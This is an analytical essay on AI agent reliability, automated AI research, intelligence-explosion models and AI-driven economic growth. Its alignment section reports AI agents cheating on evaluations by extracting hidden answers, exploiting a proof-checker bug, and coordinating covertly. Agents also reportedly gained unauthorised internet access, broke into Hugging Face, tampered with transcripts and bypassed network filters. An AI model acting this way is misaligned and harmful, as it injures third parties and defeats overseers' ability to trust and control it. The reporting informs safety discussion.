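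Differences between tasks could explain the shortfall. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length can evidently carry very different risks of failure. If failure rates vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few high ones, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A quarter of Mythos Preview's 16-hour 50% horizon is exactly its 80% horizon of 4 hours, but the match may be a coincidence because 16 hours is only a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours, the ratio would be about 0.17.

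Users deciding what to delegate may not know in advance which tasks an agent always fails, and a second attempt does not help with those tasks. If failures were random instead, an agent with even odds of success would get at least one of two attempts right 75% of the time.

Many jobs require more than 80% reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model with a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the model with a varying rate implies about 10 minutes. These models are simple, but they suggest that an agent can do little work before someone who needs near-certainty has to check it.

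A different kind of test measures consistency directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of a set of financial and data-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would have about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. Someone who saw only the 91% figure would overestimate how many questions they could safely leave to the model.

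METR also has the least data on the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version, counts only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most at the time. A model that solved one or two more of them would get a noticeably longer horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies already train their models to do for commercial reasons.

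### From tests to jobs

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do any eight-hour job. METR bases its task lengths on how long the work takes people new to the problem, such as freelancers, and an experienced employee who knows the project might finish far sooner. Its tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while real work involves other people and goals that are hard to specify. A colleague might still send back code that passes every automatic test. When METR assessed agents' work as a whole, their performance dropped substantially.

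Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do programming tasks that take a person a day may be limited to tasks of a few minutes in some other office job.

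Scores on multi-step work depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. The main pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, counts only work that meets every requirement, and one material factual error brings the score to zero. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. It would average 95% with partial credit but fully complete only 36% of such assignments. The second figure is more useful to a client who needs the whole job done.

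Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

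Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts. The agent's 50% horizon could be shorter or longer than these tasks depending on that choice. Counting cheating as failure seems most sensible for someone who wants to hand over work, because an agent that gets around the instructions has not done the job.

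Many researchers suspect that agents do well on METR's tasks because the results are easy to check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks agents are best at software tasks that are easy to verify and need little original thinking. The post tests such explanations by having GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on various properties, and finds that no simple, measurable property accounts well for what agents can do.

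METR's November update gives more direct evidence, because it includes tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR does not yet have enough tasks of this sort to establish a reliable trend.

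### What agents do at work

Data from inside AI companies avoids some of these problems because it covers tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

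These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the horizon on real work. Fitting METR's type of curve to the midpoints of the two ranges gives:

| Month | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is far below either range. Still, agents seem to have become much better at sometimes completing hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

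Naam reaches a similar conclusion from fuller data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart to the newest models gives estimates 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of this gap comes from comparing the models with different people, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Even after a full tenfold correction, the extrapolations would be three to four times too high.

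AI companies are also only one kind of workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Some real projects suit agents very well. In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The old program provides a ready-made check, because the new one has to behave the same way. Projects with such a check may therefore be automated long before shorter jobs that depend on someone's judgement.

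### Altman's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Altman claimed in mid-2025 that agents had arrived that year, so he was reporting as much as predicting. He was right about software. METR estimated that o3 could complete two-hour tasks half the time that spring, and that by the end of the year Opus 4.5 could do the same with tasks more than twice as long. But these agents still needed close supervision. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents failed on about three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. These results also don't measure whether agents made firms more productive.

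He forecast that systems able to produce novel insights would arrive in 2026. Mathematics provides the clearest test, because a model cannot copy the proof of an open conjecture from its training data. Mathematicians can also check a proof unusually rigorously by writing it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. If the proof passes, readers don't have to trust its author or follow all of its reasoning, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof adds no unjustified assumptions.

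Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. Some have Lean proofs, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, and many of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. The most famous result is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. His post is a weekly news round-up and gives no account of outside mathematicians checking the formal statement, so it is weaker evidence than the result's fame might suggest. Because Alpöge was involved, the result is also a poor test of what AI can discover alone.

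Other results have weaker support. Genewein and colleagues describe AI-generated refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow, only as "candidates". They also list OpenAI's proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, but they do not say whether a Lean version of the proof exists. Such results remain claims until specialists or a proof checker confirm them.

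Altman's second prediction therefore looks correct for mathematics, even without the unconfirmed results. AI produced novel results on some narrow problems earlier than he forecast. Genewein and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which AI found faster ways to multiply matrices. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee suggests that mathematical ability may be ahead of other skills, since Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

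The prediction is much harder to confirm for fields without a proof checker. Companies can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile. Every AI-designed evaluation in METR's test failed, which suggests that models able to prove theorems do not yet have comparable judgement about which research is worth doing.

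## From agents to superintelligence through automated AI research

An agent with poor judgement about which questions matter can still speed up AI research, because much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments. But the leaders' argument requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, until AI far surpasses people.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

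That conclusion also needs a premise about how quickly improvements become harder to make. Suppose a machine builds a successor that works twice as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work. The successor then needs 50% longer than its maker did, so progress slows even though machines do all the research.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a numerical example of the optimistic case. If AI did the research that keeps computing speeds doubling, each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, so speed in this toy model would become infinite after four years. The example leaves out the rising difficulty of achieving each further doubling.

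In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. He compares this to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself. His evidence comes largely from his own company, where some colleagues stopped writing code after Claude Opus 4.6 arrived and now manage agents and check their output. He extrapolates the 2028 date from this observation about coding.

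For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did, possibly because company staff see more of the evidence or have more at stake.

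### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, and let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. A standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, gives the rate of improvement as

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*m*

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *m* sets how much extra researchers help. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *m* is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

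growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*m* / *A*^*b*

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises, and keeping it steady takes a workforce that never stops growing.

Now let AI do all the research. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is proportional to *A* × *C*, where *C* is its computing power. Putting this in place of *R*, and absorbing the extra constant into *k*, gives

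growth rate of *A* = *k* × *C*^*m* × *A*^(*m*−*b*)

Better software now adds researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. Growth accelerates only if the ratio *m*/*b*, which economists call the return to research effort, exceeds 1.

Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes one year and computing power stays fixed. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*m*−*b*), which divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. If *m* − *b* is 0.1, successive doublings take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on. This infinite series sums to about 15 years, which is when the model reaches its singularity. If *m* − *b* is 0.5, the sum is about 3.4 years.

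| *m* − *b* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to the model's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

AI does all the research in every row, so full automation alone does not determine the outcome. The time for ten doublings is more informative than the date of the singularity, because physical limits would stop growth before it became infinite.

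Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put estimates into this equation. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They take their values from a study of three areas of AI research, in which the central estimates of *m*/*b* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for *m* and 1.01 for *b*, so *m* − *b* is 0.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

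These values are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for *m*/*b* in the three areas are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of them include values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better or more plentiful chips. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which biases the estimates downwards.

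The average value of *m*, 1.40, is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow values above 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Lowering *m* to 1 while keeping the ratio of *m* to *b* the same lengthens the forecast from 17 months to about 23. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether that ratio exceeds 1 than on the exact value of *m*.

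The equation also accounts only for growth in the number of researchers, not in their ability. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. At about 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work, that would be enough for 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The equation doesn't show whether 20 million copies of a good researcher could match one genius.

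### Scarce chips, slow experiments and human work

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run AI workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Experiments used most of the rest.

One way to include experiments is to write research input as

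*R* = (*A* × *C*)^*s* × *E*^(1−*s*)

where *E* is a fixed supply of experiments and *s* is the weight on thinking. The growth rate of *A* then contains *A*^(*ms*−*b*), and growth accelerates only if *s* exceeds *b*/*m*. With the average values above, thinking must have a weight of at least 72%. If thinking and experiments had equal weight, even the highest central estimate of 1.9 would be too low.

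This formula still lets extra researchers partly make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how far they can by measuring the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. In the baseline model, chips and researchers replace each other easily. But when the model allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity falls to about zero, so ten times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve nothing extra. The two results conflict, and both rest on limited data on computing and wages.

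The disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which eases the shortage. Chan and colleagues point out that developers already extrapolate from very small runs. But some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing.

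Experiments also take time. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per feedback loop shrinks toward zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on total two years, but with loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. Today's largest training runs can take three months or more, and nobody expects that time to fall to zero.

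The minimum time that experiments take is a strong objection to a literal singularity, but a much weaker one to very rapid progress. If *m* − *b* is 0.5, each training run doubles *A*, and no run can take less than three months, then the first four doublings take 2.6 years in total, as before, and each later one takes three months. Software becomes about 1,000 times more efficient after 4.1 years, compared with 3.3 years without the minimum, and from then on it improves 16-fold a year.

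Tasks that only people can do also limit how much AI can speed up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which let a company run more AI workers, from capability gains, which reduce the share of research tasks that need a person. If people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 10 times faster, however many AI workers there are. If a more capable system can do half of the work left to people, the limit rises to 20 times. The model covers only this obstacle and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

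Several weak feedback loops can also combine into a strong one. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* AI can improve both software and chips, and improvements in each help improve the other. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the model puts the strength of every link into a matrix and tests whether its dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, exceeds 1. For example, if software and chips each feed back on themselves with strength 0.6 and on each other with strength 0.5, the eigenvalue is 1.1. Progress then accelerates, although either loop alone would fade. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so the combined loop would run more slowly than one made only of software.

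### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, describes four routes to superintelligence, one of which is recursive self-improvement. The routes can operate together, and progress on one may speed up another.

| Route | Main frictions | What might ease them |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up computing, models and data | Good training text may run out this decade; money, chips and energy may fall short | Simulations, AI-generated data, income from AI |
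| New designs or training methods | Breakthroughs are hard to predict, and AI trained on human ideas may not form new ones | AI that helps with the search; learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Groups of cooperating agents | Similar agents may gain little from teamwork, and mistakes can spread through a group | Specialisation and better rules for cooperation |
| Recursive self-improvement | Research gets harder, and tests may not keep up with the systems | Cheap AI researchers; automated tests |

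Scaling is the only route with a long record to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the yearly rise would be about 4.5-fold. Income from AI products may therefore determine how long scaling can continue.

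Genewein and colleagues' most fundamental doubt is whether AI can develop new concepts. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine human concepts, it may have to discover new ones through physical experiments, and only as fast as those experiments can be run. They call this "abstraction barrier" a hypothesis, and add that a very large group of fast, human-level systems might still outperform any human organisation.

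AI can also improve itself without rewriting its own code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess by training on games it played against itself. Agents could similarly produce proofs, tools and notes that are used to train their successors, or divide up work so efficiently that the resources saved can run more agents. Such loops may already exist in a weak form. Genewein and colleagues assign no probabilities to the routes and treat the size of each friction as an open research question.

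### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that so extraordinary a claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single process that is hard to improve can hold back all the others, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in what computers can do.

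Supporters of the hypothesis can answer each point, though not equally well. The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year of growth in effective computing power. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could supply enough researchers. But an 18-fold increase sustains progress only until problems become 18 times harder, which happens sooner when progress is faster. The reply therefore works only if *m* exceeds *b*, which is the point in dispute.

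Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors found conditions under which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the processes that are hard to automate. This shows that an explosion is possible in a model, but nobody has measured which research tasks will resist automation. Ord answers the objection about physical limits by arguing that accelerating growth needs to last only for a while. If those limits are many orders of magnitude above today's AI, growth could change the world before they slow it down.

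Thorstad's point about linear improvement depends on how one measures ability. Epoch's index of general AI capabilities fits his description, since it rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computing power. But if each point made researchers 15% more productive, 15 points would make them about eight times as productive, and linear growth on the index would mean exponential growth in research productivity. It would therefore be useful to know how much each point increases a researcher's productivity.

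### How much AI research AI already does

The companies produce most of the relevant data, and they have reasons to advertise their progress. The table draws on the accounts by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, and on one outside test.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of Anthropic's approved code | Low single digits in January 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
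| Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026; 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat people at choosing the next research step | 50% for 2025 models; 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
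| Productivity gain from using AI | About 4-fold at Anthropic; 1.4 to 2-fold in METR's survey of technical workers | The workers' own estimates |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its internal coding agents | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Open-ended questions from two unpublished papers | All the engineering done; no substantial progress on the questions | Outside researchers |

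The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of the pace of research. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher gets 1.7 times as much done. Even that figure assumes checking the AI's code takes no time, whereas Clark describes colleagues moving into a "verification layer" above the agents. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, because agents may write longer programs than people would.

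Anthropic's 26% figure, from its R&D Automation Index, is more relevant because it covers research and development as a whole. If AI did that share of the work without taking up anyone's time, the same staff could produce about 35% more. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and outsiders cannot yet check them. The rise within six months is still striking, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect the level much more than the trend.

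OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. In October its agents still could not finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so the system needs a lot of help.

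*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides the best independent check. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approaches. Even so, the result fits METR's finding that models designed poor evaluations, and it suggests that agents are now weaker at choosing what to investigate than at engineering.

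### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, turn such evidence into a rough test. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency > 1

If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power. They set the first quantity at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

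The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of less than 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's engineers estimated, the gain was about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold rise. If productivity only doubled, the gain was 4% per point.

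The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, this estimate raises the return to research in their formula to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough for acceleration. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, given the 100-fold rise at OpenAI, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation identifies what companies should measure, but it cannot yet establish whether they have passed the threshold.

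Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56. If it stayed there, long-run progress would be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as growth in people and computing power would produce without feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic, and shows that feedback can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. In the earlier case where *m* − *b* is 0.1, for example, the growth rate is only 41% higher after five doublings, which take more than four years, and noisy data could easily hide that change.

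An acceleration might also be narrow. Computers can check many algorithms as easily as they check proofs, so Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at optimising software and proving theorems while progress in less tidy fields remains slow. A burst of progress could also run out. If a piece of software already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, researchers can at most double its efficiency. Superintelligence requires ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, so even a proven acceleration in AI research would leave part of the leaders' claim unproven.

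Forecasters were divided too. In August 2025, experts in a METR pilot study gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, while superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the growth in effective computing power if ideas became harder to find or chips ran short.

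### Whether the system does what people want

The superintelligence must also pursue what people want, and automated research makes this harder to check. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they will have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the successors it helps to build. If each generation had a 5% chance of passing on a serious hidden flaw, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be 36%. AI can also do safety research, and Clark describes an experiment in which one person directed nine agents working on alignment. The outcome depends partly on whether oversight improves as quickly as the systems do.

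Weak tests are dangerous when AI systems are strongly optimised to pass them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a test would reward cheating and might pass it on to the next generation of systems.

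Something similar happened outside a simulation in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

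This incident delayed further progress. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

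In September an OpenAI agent bypassed network filters during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

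OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic announced its six-week training delay at the end of November. Safety problems have therefore already delayed AI development, though the known delays so far amount to weeks. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a company that paused for two weeks would lose 20 weeks of progress at today's pace, and a rival that kept going would gain a much larger lead than it would today.

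## How automation could raise economic growth, and what limits it

The leaders' next claim is that economic output will rise greatly if AI comes to outperform people at most cognitive work and does what they want. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade.

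Differences in growth rates compound. An economy that grows by 2% a year, about the rate at which American income per person has risen over the past century, is 22% larger after ten years. It is 2.6 times as large if it grows by 10% a year, four times as large at 15%, and almost 14 times as large at 30%. The United States now produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so a decade of 30% growth would raise its annual output above $400 trillion.

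Economic growth has sped up before. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, and 2.8% in the 20th century, according to *Eureka all day long* (2025). Economists who expect AI to speed up growth again mainly argue that machines will replace workers and that machines will find new ideas.

### Machines that replace workers

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In its most common form,

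*Y* = *B* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour and *B* is total factor productivity. If *a* is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 32%, because each worker can make good use of only so many machines. Doubling it again adds another 32% but costs twice as much. Eventually all investment goes into replacing equipment that wears out, and growth stops unless *B* rises.

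If AI and robots could do every job, people could build more "workers" in the same way as they build more machines. The model then reduces to

*Y* = *B* × *K*

Economists call this an AK model, because they usually write *A* where this formula has *B*. Doubling the machines now doubles output. If the economy invests a share *v* of its output, and a share *δ* of its capital wears out each year, then

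growth rate = *v* × *B* − *δ*

and growth can continue at that rate without a single new idea.

Growth need not be fast, though. Full automation removes diminishing returns, but explosive growth also requires machines that produce a lot relative to their cost and lose value slowly. In the calibration used in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the American economy has about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. If the economy invested a quarter of its output, the formula would give growth of 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or 2.1% a year, which is no faster than today. If each dollar of machines instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20%. But if those machines also became obsolete as quickly as computer chips, losing perhaps 20% of their value each year, growth would fall to 5%.

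Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI workers could meet this requirement. They define explosive growth as growth about ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their argument, assumes that computing costs no less than it does today and that an AI worker needs about as much of it as a human brain. Even then, AI workers would be cheap enough that people would spend much of any extra income on more of them, and the effective workforce would grow by more than 10% a year. The amount of computing an AI worker would need is very uncertain.

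A more detailed model by Anton Korinek and Don Suh gives growth of about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts like Erdil and Besiroglu's rely heavily on the AK model. It also predicts an intelligence explosion, but with far less effect on growth. The arithmetic above supports part of this objection, since the same model gives 2% or 20% growth depending on a productivity figure that nobody has measured for an automated economy.

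### Machines that find new ideas

In an ordinary Solow economy, an invention that raises *B* by 50% makes the economy permanently larger, but growth later returns to its old rate. In the fully automated economy, the same invention raises growth from 2.1% to 5.7% a year, and one that doubles *B* raises it to 9.3%. If machines also do the research, a larger economy can do more of it, which leads to more inventions, and growth keeps accelerating.

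Automation can accelerate growth even when ideas become harder to find. An intelligence explosion in software alone requires the return to research effort to exceed 1, because the supply of chips stays fixed. An automated economy keeps building more chips and AI researchers, which can make up for the rising difficulty of research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that models with automated research can reach a singularity. Growth that depends on expanding the whole economy would be slower than a software-only explosion, because factories and power stations take longer to build than software takes to copy.

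Davidson (2021) uses history to support this idea in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, higher output allowed the population to grow, and larger populations produced more ideas, which raised output again. In the late 19th century, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer brought extra workers. Output per person in those countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI workers would restore this feedback, because a richer economy could build more of them.

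Davidson's account explains both the long acceleration and its end. But estimates of output thousands of years ago are rough, and other theories also fit a handful of accelerations. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu's opponent warns that a model's simplifications become less trustworthy the further people apply it beyond the conditions it describes.

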